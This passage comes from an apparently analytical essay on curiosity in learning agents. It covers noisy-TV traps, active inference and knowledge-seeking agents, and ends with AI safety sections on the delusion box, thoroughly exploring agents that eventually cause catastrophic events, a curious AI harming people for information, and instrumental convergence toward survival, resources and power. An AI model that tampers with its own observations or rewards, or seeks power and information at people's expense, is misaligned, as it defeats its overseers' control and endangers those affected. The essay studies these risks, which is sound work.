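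With ordinary walls, the agents with both an entropy reward and a curiosity reward did best, whichever kind of curiosity they had. Agents with neither did worst, and usually settled on the first exit they found. In the first maze, agents rewarded for prediction error chose the correct exit significantly less often when the walls flickered, with or without the entropy reward. Some only travelled in circles near the walls. In the second experiment, agents with prediction-error curiosity alone did worse with flickering walls in all three mazes, and those that also had the entropy reward did worse in the smallest and the largest. The flickering did not measurably harm agents rewarded for changes in latent state.

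Tinker and colleagues capped the latent-state reward at 1 per step, but the cap alone does not rule out a trap. At the agents' discount factor of 0.9, a wall that gave the maximum reward for 30 steps would be worth about 9.6 points, more than the distant exit's average of 5. The cap could still have made the walls less distinctive if ordinary views often reached it too. None of the six types had an uncapped latent-state reward, so the experiment does not show how much the cap contributed.

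The noise was also easy for the network to learn to ignore. Tinker and colleagues explain that the network can come to expect the noise, so that receiving it does not change the latent state. Training encourages this because the network uses the latent state to predict the next image, and a wall's current colour does not help with that if the colour changes at every step. Encoding the colour would therefore add complexity without improving accuracy.

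A wall that kept each colour for several steps would be a harder test. Encoding the current colour would help the network predict the next image, and every change of colour would then bring a reward. The randomness would be in the hidden state, and true information gain does not filter that out either. The maze experiments therefore show that curiosity based on free energy can ignore noise in the observations, but they do not test it against a hidden state that keeps changing at random. Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error, and note that it can be hard to find a combination that makes the agent ignore useless noise.

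The group later gave the same kind of curiosity to a simulated robot with wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. In Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026), the robot learned to obey commands such as "push red cube". Ten robots each trained for 60,000 episodes on 60 of the 180 possible commands. Those that were curious about all their senses, including a voice that named whatever they had just done, reached 85% success on the 120 commands they had not trained on, and robots with less curiosity did worse. According to OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, halfway through training the robots still knocked objects over, although no task required it. This helped them because the objects behaved in ways they could learn. The result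 is evidence that this curiosity is useful, but none of the study's three experiments put a robot near a source of endless noise, so they did not test whether it would get trapped there.

### Subtracting the noise

Outside active inference, two well-known remedies for the noisy television changed what the agent predicts. The first, from 2017, used inverse dynamics features, which keep only what the agent can affect, so the agent ignores leaves moving in the wind. The second, random network distillation, from 2018, has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network from the current observation. The observation fully determines that output, so the agent can learn to predict it for any picture it has seen often enough.

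Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, showed that inverse dynamics features and random network distillation both fail when the agent controls the noise. They added an action to the video games Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Because the photographs depended on the agent's action, the inverse dynamics features did not remove them. Random network distillation seems to fail when the supply of new photographs is large, because the agent never sees any one photograph often enough for its novelty bonus to fade.

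Their own agent uses error minus predicted noise. One output of its network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts the variance of the error. The reward is

$$r = (\text{error})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

averaged over the pixels, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract.

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. Each image of a 0 was followed by the same image, and each 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Plain prediction error kept giving a much larger reward for the random pairs, while the new reward eventually became equal for both. In a grid of rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. Agents rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer places as a result, while agents using the new method were hardly affected. In the two games, the new method did best when the random photographs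 were available. Without them, the two older remedies did better.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the game Bank Heist, where a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent driven by prediction error, using inverse dynamics features, kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new positions. This happened to earn a high score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The agent that subtracted predicted noise explored more of the maze but scored less, so the score alone was a misleading measure of exploration.

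The subtraction can also remove too much, because the second output learns to match the size of the error whatever its cause. If the network keeps making the same large mistake about something it could learn, the predicted noise can grow to match it, and the reward disappears before the agent learns it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between noise and learnable error, and that the noise estimates become less reliable in the unfamiliar places where a curious agent goes. In the two games they set $\eta$ to 2, so noise that the network had fully learned gave a negative reward on average. Like an agent that minimises ambiguity, theirs would tend to avoid noisy places even when they mattered.

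### Rewarding progress

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues that methods based on uncertainty eventually escape noise, but only after wasting many observations on it. Its alternative, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards improvement in prediction, as Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error was before its last update. The reward is the second network's prediction minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. On pure noise, individual rewards vary with each random picture but average zero once the first network has stopped improving.

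Keeping an old copy of the first network would be simpler, but the paper proves that comparing with one particular old network can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. The second network avoids this by predicting an average. Under the paper's assumptions, the reward is then at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this inequality doesn't rule out a source that gives a larger reward and less information than another.

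The paper also reports a repeat of the test using digits. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The reward based on error minus predicted noise took about 400 steps to do so, and for part of that time it would have drawn an agent to the random pairs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents rewarded for learning progress visited more places than the other agents when a wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an action brought up random photographs (1,340). Without noise, agents rewarded for observations unlike earlier ones did slightly better.

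The clearest comparison comes from a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The scores measure how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
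| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Prediction error on inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but its lead over disagreement was small compared with the 15-point standard deviation across its own runs. Without noise, it covered clearly less than disagreement. This fits the earlier calculation, in which learning progress fades faster than information gain. An agent that quickly stops exploring noise may also stop exploring things it is learning slowly.

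In three Atari games, each tested with and without random photographs as noise, learning progress gave the highest score in four of the six cases. In Space Invaders, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the method that scored highest without noise scored zero when noise was added. Learning progress also scored within 20 million steps in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

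These results support the claim that methods based on uncertainty are slow to leave sources of noise, but errors in their estimates don't explain all of the delay. Even an active inference agent that followed its true information gain would watch unfamiliar noise for a while, and it would leave later than an agent that followed learning progress.

### Estimates that miss what matters

Disagreement among models measures uncertainty only if the models differ wherever they lack data, but models with the same design and training often make the same mistakes.

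Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, built an agent that follows expected free energy without preferences. It seeks information about the parameters of its world and, once it has learned them, favours actions with predictable results. They first defined the information term as disagreement among five networks that estimate future returns. Because the networks were trained on shared targets, their disagreement fell to about $10^{-7}$, which left the agent with almost no curiosity. Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore used a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in a given situation.

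The experiments tested the agent on two small grids. In one, it tried to catch butterflies that moved at random, and the other was a maze with a single exit. The table shows the average number of butterflies caught per episode and, for the maze, the best success rate over 20 consecutive episodes.

| Agent | Butterflies caught | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0% |
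| Surprise minimiser | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| Count-based agent | 3.47 | 79% |

The surprise minimiser failed in the maze because it stayed put, as the dark-room objection predicts. The count-based agent did reasonably well on both grids with the same settings, but so did random network distillation, which was only slightly behind on butterflies and ahead in the maze. Once the count-based agent had explored the maze, it largely stopped going to the exit, and its success rate had fallen to 4% by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted this because the agent had no preference for the exit.

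Counting also depends on the designer's decision about where to place the noise. The count-based agent tracked its own position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not where the butterflies were. If it had counted every arrangement of butterflies as a separate situation, nearly every step would have produced a new one, and its curiosity would hardly have faded.

The fault can be more dangerous in an agent that plans by imagining the future. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that chose its route by minimising a version of expected free energy, with disagreement among five predictors as the information term. They trained a detector to find obstacles in the car's latent state and measured the probability that it would score a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one, which is 0.5 for guessing.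 The probability was 0.85 when the latent state came from real images, but only 0.71 after the car had imagined 15 steps ahead, so the car was planning with less information about obstacles.

Disagreement among the five predictors was little better than guessing as a sign of an obstacle, scoring 0.52, because they all stopped tracking the obstacles in the same way. The car avoided all 28 obstacles in the main test when it had special access to their coordinates and control rules that used them, but avoided none of 9 without that access and those rules.

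Kwon and colleagues present this as a case study of a single trained model. They also trained the detector on latent states from real images, which may explain some of its decline on imagined ones. An obstacle can be dangerous without being uncertain, so the 0.52 doesn't directly prove that the estimate of information gain was bad. But the car had lost information about what was ahead, and a good measure of its uncertainty should have risen. Agents of this kind can get caught by noise if they overestimate information gain, or ignore something important if they underestimate it.

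### People and unlearnable activities

Active inference is also a theory of brains, so experiments on people can test whether expected free energy describes human curiosity. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the brain may use acetylcholine, one of its chemical messengers, to separate noise from learnable uncertainty. They propose testing this with mice in a virtual corridor where one place has random outcomes. The acetylcholine level there should stay high if it tracks noise, but fall with experience if it tracks what the animal can still learn.

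In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues gave 382 people a choice of four activities. In each, participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster would eat, and were then told the answer. Three activities followed rules, each harder than the last, and the fourth had random answers. After 15 compulsory rounds of each activity, participants chose freely for 250 rounds. About half were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and the others could do as they liked.

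The people preparing for a test spent 37% of their rounds, about 92, on the random activity, which nobody could learn. They would have spent 25% on it by choosing blindly. The others spent 23% of their rounds on it and favoured the easiest activity, at 33%. Ten and colleagues found that the best models of people's choices included both success rate and learning progress. Success rate explained why people avoided easy activities, and learning progress explained why they favoured activities in which they were improving.

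*Beyond Noisy-TVs* cites this study as evidence that people's attention to progress makes them naturally robust to noise. The choices of the group told to learn do not fit that description well, because learning progress may have limited the attraction of the random activity but did not remove it.

Expected free energy can explain the behavior of the second group, who had no test, more easily than that of the first. Under the usual tally rule, an activity's novelty depends on how often a person has tried it, whether its answers are random or predictable. Novelty alone would therefore lead people to divide their time roughly equally among the activities. Adding a preference for being right would shift some of that time to the easiest activity, which is broadly what the second group did.

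The behavior of the people told to learn is harder to explain. Each monster in the random activity varied in two features. If each feature had two values, there would be four kinds of monster and 16 fixed rules for what they eat. The chance that at least one of these rules would fit 15 random answers is at most 1 in 2,048. An ideal learner who considered only fixed rules and pure chance would have identified the activity as random by the end of the compulsory rounds. People who kept trying may have suspected a more complicated rule, such as one that depended on the order of the monsters. An active inference agent that considered such rules would also keep looking, so the theory can explain the result, but only by assuming that these people considered them too.

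Other experiments support a role for learning progress when there is something to learn. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move between environments with noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress, and they chose where to go next by how much progress they expected and how new the place looked. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found similar preferences in 102 children playing a hiding game. Both studies used learnable patterns, so their results do not show what people do when there is only noise.

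It is also unclear how to measure progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that agents using the usual formula can explore poorly, and propose measuring the size of a change in performance, whether it is an improvement or a decline. This would help when the rules of an activity change, because a sudden decline then means that there is something new to learn. But it could also make noise attractive again. If someone guesses at random in two blocks of ten rounds, their success rate will differ between the blocks by about 18 percentage points on average. The absolute measure would keep counting such differences as progress, whereas signed changes would cancel out over time.

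### People who return to random places

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested people in an environment closer to a noisy television. Participants moved through 61 linked images by clicking one of three discs below each. Three images were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each participant had to reach a goal five times. Along the way, one disc led into a set of 50 images, where two of the three discs jumped to another of the 50 at random and the third led back out. The path to one goal was fixed, and reaching either of the other two was so improbable that no one would do it.

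The researchers assigned the value of the reachable goal at random. People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, while those who had found the 4-franc goal had none. Among the 57 people in the analysis, the 2-franc group searched the longest and spent the most time among the random images. They searched for about as long on their last trip as on their second. Even in the 4-franc group, some people kept returning to the random images. Getting lost does not fully explain this, since 30 of the 57 people could draw the whole path to the goal afterwards.

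Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to people's choices. The first included a reward for reaching rarely visited images, which they call novelty. The second rewarded information about where each disc led (information gain), the third rewarded surprising transitions, and the fourth had no curiosity reward. The novelty model fitted best in all three groups, followed by the information gain model. By the fifth trip, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. In active inference, "novelty" refers to information about parameters, which is different because an image can be rarely visited even if a person knows exactly which disc leads to it.

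Both information terms in expected free energy have close counterparts among these models. Parameter information gain is information about where the discs lead. State information gain from a click was the average surprise of the result, because participants could see which image they were on. For a jump among 50 equally likely images, that is 5.6 bits every time. An active inference agent that included this term would have kept returning to the random images, as people did. But the surprise model is based on seeking the same quantity, and it fitted people's choices less well than the novelty model.

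This is evidence against either term as a full account of what these people did. It does not test active inference as a whole, because none of the four models combined the two terms or planned by expected free energy. The models had about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of behaviour that may not reflect how people think. Expected free energy would also partly predict the 2-franc group's long searches from preferences alone, since better goals did exist. The 4-franc group is the better test of curiosity for its own sake, but it had only 17 people.

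The task may also have encouraged people to look for rare images. *Novelty is not surprise* had already found that novelty explained people's choices better than surprise or uncertainty in a similar task without the random images. It suggests that visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to look for a goal when people know it exists but not how to reach it, and that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek out uncertainty instead. Unlike static, each random image was a distinct picture that a person could recognise. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the images to television channels or the endless videos on social media.

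Seeking rarely visited places can be useful in itself. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six kinds of curiosity in many artificial environments. In most of them, agents that sought information gain were best at discovering new places and learning how the environment worked, while agents that sought rarely visited places spread their visits most evenly. Spreading visits evenly matters in a changing world, because an agent that never returns to a place will miss whatever has appeared there since. Expected free energy has no separate term for rarity, but an agent whose tallies fade over time would also return to places it had neglected.

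## Agents that want only knowledge

The people who kept returning to the random images had money to earn as well as curiosity to satisfy. An active inference agent without goals shows what curiosity does by itself. If the agent likes all $N$ possible observations equally, each has a preference of $1/N$, and expected free energy becomes

$$G(\pi) = \ln N - \text{expected information gain}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the agent picks the policy that it expects to teach it the most.

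Most of the theory about such agents comes from work outside active inference on variants of AIXI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal reward-seeking agent. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but researchers can prove things about it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaced the reward with knowledge, so the agent's only goal is to explore its world completely.

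### Entropy-seekers and information-seekers

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines two knowledge-seeking agents, one for each of two meanings of "knowledge". Let $\nu$ be one of the environments the agent considers, $w_\nu$ its current probability, and $\nu(e)$ the probability of the next observation $e$ in that environment. The agent's overall forecast is the weighted average $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$.

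The entropy-seeking agent maximises the entropy of this forecast, $H[\xi]$, so it goes wherever it is least able to predict what it will see. The information-seeking agent maximises how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. For a single step, this is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, D_{KL}[\nu\,\|\,\xi] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\ln\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = H[\xi] - \sum_\nu w_\nu H[\nu].$$

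The last term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew its environment. Only the information-seeker subtracts this randomness, so noise attracts the entropy-seeker but not the information-seeker.

For example, a machine might have a red button that shows a random number from 1 to 16, and a blue button that either always rings a bell or always sounds a buzzer, though the agent doesn't know which. Each press of the red button gives 4 bits of entropy but no information. The first press of the blue button gives 1 bit of both, and later presses give neither. An agent that seeks entropy will press red forever, while one that seeks information will press blue once and then be indifferent between the buttons.

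In a world without randomness, the subtracted term is zero and the two agents want the same thing. Leike and Hutter report that both eventually perform as well as possible, by their own standards, in every deterministic computable environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that in random environments the information-seeker does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

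The agent has this immunity only if its hypotheses include random environments. If it considers only deterministic ones, each hypothesis must specify every number the red button will ever show. The agent then treats every press as ruling out fifteen-sixteenths of the possibilities, which counts as 4 bits of information.

An active inference agent with flat preferences can behave as an information-seeker or an entropy-seeker. Its novelty term makes it an information-seeker because parameters stay fixed, as the identity of the environment does. Its state information gain does the same if its model treats the noise as part of the observations. But state information gain makes the agent an entropy-seeker if the randomness is in a hidden state that it sees clearly, as in Model B of the television, or if its model is linear-Gaussian with fixed sensor noise.

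The universal information-seeker doesn't have this problem because its hypotheses are whole environments, and both models of the television describe the same environment. A designer could protect an active inference agent in the same way by keeping novelty and dropping state information gain, but the agent would then have little reason to track things that move.

### Hooked on noise

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small, computable versions of these agents that run in a web browser. In the "Hooked on noise" demonstration, the agents explored a maze on a 10×10 grid. A tile next to the starting square produced random observations. The tile had so many possible outputs that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to see elsewhere.

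Aslanides tested two entropy-seekers. The "Shannon" agent gets a utility of $-\log \xi(e)$ from each observation, which averages to the entropy above. The "Square" agent gets $-\xi(e)$, which also rewards improbable observations but has an upper limit. Both stopped at the random tile and watched it for the rest of the run, while the information-seeker explored the maze normally.

Aslanides built this maze to trap the entropy-seekers. The information-seeker had an easy task because it already knew the tile was noise, so watching it did not change the agent's beliefs. A second experiment used a maze without the random tile, where the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The table shows the share of reachable squares that each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

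| Agent | Model with exactly one dispenser | Model with each square independent |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker | 77% | 99% |
| Square entropy-seeker | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon entropy-seeker | 66% | 73% |

With the one-dispenser model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The entropy-seekers stayed there because the dispenser was the only thing they still could not predict. The information-seeker had no reason to prefer any action, so it wandered at random and happened to visit a few more squares. With the other model, finding a dispenser reveals nothing about the remaining squares, so the information-seeker kept exploring. The Shannon agent's low score there may be partly due to the software, which has trouble planning when utility has no upper limit.

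The entropy-seekers also collected more reward than an agent built to seek reward, because the only noise came from the source of reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeker did so badly and did not rule out a bug.

### The delusion box

Besides finding noise in the world, a capable agent might be able to change what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which agents would do so. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that can replace the real observation with any other before the agent receives it.

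A reward-seeker would program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it can earn honestly if so. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would give perfect rewards. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

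An agent that can honestly earn 0.5 per step will start by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. In a related demonstration in AIXIjs, a reward-seeking agent could step on a tile that set all its future rewards to about $10^{16}$. As soon as the tile was within six steps, the agent's planning range, it stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile.

A prediction-seeker, which gets utility for each correct forecast, would have the box show it something perfectly predictable, because the real world would only cause it to make errors. This is the dark-room problem again, except that the agent doesn't have to go to a dark room to make its observations predictable.

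A knowledge-seeker gains by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. When it uses the box, it sees the output of a program it wrote itself instead of observations from the environment. It can learn from this output that the box works, but after that the output rules out no further hypotheses, and the agent misses the observations that would. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker will not consistently use the box.

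Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that they are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments". Their argument about knowledge-seekers concerns an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the conclusion may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations.

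I think this second reservation is more serious, because Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker is an entropy-seeker. If the box could flip ten fair coins per step, it would provide 10 bits of entropy each step, and an entropy-seeker would use it whenever the real world provided less. The box would be a noisy television that the agent could switch on anywhere. An information-seeker that knew the coins were fair would gain no information from the flips and would keep observing the world. So the argument is sound for information-seekers, but it holds for entropy-seekers only if they have no access to a source of randomness.

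Hibbard also objects that knowledge-seekers are too specialised to be much help, because designers want agents that do other things without deceiving themselves. Active inference agents with goals do face the problem of self-deception. Suppose an agent prefers seeing food to not seeing it by 4 to 1. If it can't reach real food, using the box to fake the sight of food improves its pragmatic value by 2 bits per step, so it will use the box unless real observations offer at least 2 bits more information than the box does.

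Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of over its observations. In one example, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches a variable it cannot see directly. The variable usually follows a fixed cycle but has a 1% chance of changing randomly at each step, so the agent has to keep checking its real observations. If it faked them, it would lose track of the variable. In active inference, placing prior preferences on hidden states has a similar effect, provided the agent's model separates its observations from the actual state of the world. Hibbard supports the proposal with examples rather than a general proof, and the designer must know enough about the world to specify which part of the model matters.

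### What thorough exploration costs

Avoiding the delusion box means learning from the real world, where some mistakes are permanent. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense for an agent that wants only knowledge, since a trap would prevent all the learning it still expected to do.

But the protection weakens as the agent learns. Suppose a door has a 10% chance of leading into a trap, and the agent would see whether it does before the trap closed. Opening the door would give the agent 0.47 bits of information. If it expects to learn another 20 bits elsewhere, opening the door now would lose it 2 bits on average, so it leaves the door shut. Once it has learned everything else, it opens the door, because the trap can no longer keep it from learning anything and its flat preferences give it no other reason to avoid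 being trapped.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result about reward-seekers that explore thoroughly. Their theorem covers "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents, which are agents whose expected future reward in any computable environment approaches, with probability 1, the best possible from their current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it by getting as much reward as the trap allows.

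The theorem has two further conditions. First, the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Second, the event stays accessible, meaning that a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan of some number of steps causes the event with at least some constant probability $\varepsilon$. The event then happens with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues' main example is the agent's destruction. Either the agent is eventually destroyed, or at some point it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they call being "incapacitated".

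The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some plan only 50 times and then gives it up forever. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it the 51st try would bring maximal reward from then on. The agent would behave the same way in that environment and miss the reward, so it would not be optimal there. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of tries. If the agent keeps trying a plan that has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 1,000 tries and below 1% after 5,000.

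"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the alternative, since it also covers an agent whose surroundings someone has made permanently safe. Cohen and colleagues reply that a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability to act. That seems plausible, but it is not part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't specify how long any of this takes.

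The result applies to agents that use information-seeking to explore. One such agent, Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less often, but it never stops completely. Cohen and colleagues tested Inq and two similar agents on a 10×10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, left its exploring to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor take about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the other three agents.

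Agents that stop trying to learn everything, such as AIXI, can escape the theorem. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays 0 until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. AIXI has good reason to try the risky action at the start. If the action still pays nothing at step 100, the probability that it will ever pay is 1 in 103, and further tries are not worth the lost reward. AIXI might be wrong to stop and never find out, but Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. An active inference agent with strong preferences behaves in much the same way, as the slot-machine agents did when they abandoned the best arm.

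### Would a curious AI protect people?

Some people hope that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be on humanity's side because a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without them. Twelve years earlier, Ring and Orseau had concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence", though their reason was that it does not deceive itself, not that it would be kind.

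Musk's argument has some merit. Human extinction would permanently destroy a source of information that an AI could not easily replace. An information-seeker would count this as a loss, just as it counts falling into a trap. If it expected to learn another 1,000 bits from people, an action with a 1% chance of killing everyone would reduce that expectation by 10 bits. It would avoid the action unless it expected to learn more than 10 bits by taking it.

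But one can study something without caring what happens to it. Biologists find fruit flies interesting, and breed and kill them in large numbers. The information-seeker's score has no term for anyone's welfare. If it expected to learn as much from a harmful experiment as from a harmless one, it would be indifferent between them, and if it expected to learn 0.01 bits more from the harmful one, it would choose that one. It also does not fully know how people react to pain, hunger and fear, so it could learn more by causing them.

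The agent also would not need everyone. The frequency of a trait is like the bias of a coin, so an agent that has already examined a million people would learn almost nothing about it from the next one. Each person would still offer something new, because individuals differ in ways these statistics leave out, but the agent would weigh that against what else it could learn with the same resources. Hibbard warns that knowledge-seekers could take harmful actions as a means to their ends, even though they have no use for the delusion box.

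People also might not stay interesting to the agent. An information-seeker would eventually learn all it can about the fixed facts of human nature, though people are so complicated that this could take a very long time. An entropy-seeker would never lose interest, but it may prefer static to people, because static is as unpredictable as a screen can be, while parts of a picture of a person can be predicted from other parts.

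The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is a further reason for doubt, because it applies beyond the agent's own destruction to any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions and observations, including the death of everyone around it. An agent that explores thoroughly enough to meet their standard will eventually cause such an event if it keeps getting opportunities to do so.

Musk may have had a warmer kind of curiosity in mind, like that of a naturalist who is fond of the animals she studies. A designer could try to build this by giving the agent a preference for people's welfare as well as a desire to learn. But only the preference would protect people, and under expected free energy, a large enough expected information gain could still outweigh it.

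## From wanting information to wanting resources and access

To learn something, an agent usually needs something else first. It might need a key to an archive or a telescope to see a distant star, or it might just need to stay switched on. An agent that wants information therefore has a reason to want these things too, even if its designer gave it no preference for them.

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same few means, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for all of those goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. An active inference agent has two reasons to pursue information. Information helps it get the outcomes it prefers, as it helps almost any agent, and the epistemic term in its score also gives it a reason to seek information for its own sake.

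### Free information and Good's theorem

The first reason rests on a theorem named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931, according to *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024). By the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and it expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice.

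The proof is short. Let $EU(a|e)$ be the expected utility of act $a$ once the agent has seen evidence $e$. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each piece of evidence, while an agent that does not look has to pick one act for all of them:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a|e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a|e).$$

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done without looking. Pettigrew's example is someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a dry walk without one is worth 10, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. If the chance of rain is 30%, the umbrella is the better choice, because going without it has an expected value of only 7. A perfect forecast raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

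Philosophers have found cases in which free evidence does harm. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and a predictor who has studied its program and can predict its choices perfectly. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would later hand over one paperclip, the agent already has 100 extra. Before making that choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

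Once the agent has heard the prediction, it gains nothing by handing over a paperclip, so it would refuse. The predictor would have foreseen this and awarded nothing. If the agent stays ignorant and chooses whichever act would be the best news about its situation, it hands over the paperclip and turns out to have the 100. It has then given up 91 and is 9 ahead. An agent that could commit itself to handing over the paperclip would have no reason to give anything up to stay ignorant.

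Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and should look first only when looking is a way to do that. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities. Most everyday choices are unlike these cases, but an AI might meet a reliable predictor more often than people do, because a program is easier to inspect and copy than a person.

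### Information as a kind of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) derives the value of information from a general account of power. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

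The agent's goals are random, meaning that each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite and no set of goals is ruled out. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. If the larger set of outcomes extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, whatever its goals are.

Information is a form of power because an agent that looks keeps all its old options, including ignoring what it saw. Survival is another form, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could bring about roughly the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power may expand the set of available lotteries in every direction, but Tarsney considers this link more tenuous because it assumes that these resources help with any goal.

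Tarsney does not calculate how much more likely the agent is to choose power, because that depends on how its goals arise. As a simple example, suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the agent can look at the answer before choosing between two acts. Its utility for each of the four combinations of answer and act is drawn independently from the same distribution. Half the time, the same act is best whatever the answer, so looking makes no difference. The other half of the time, looking is strictly better. If the agent breaks ties at random, it looks 75% of the time.

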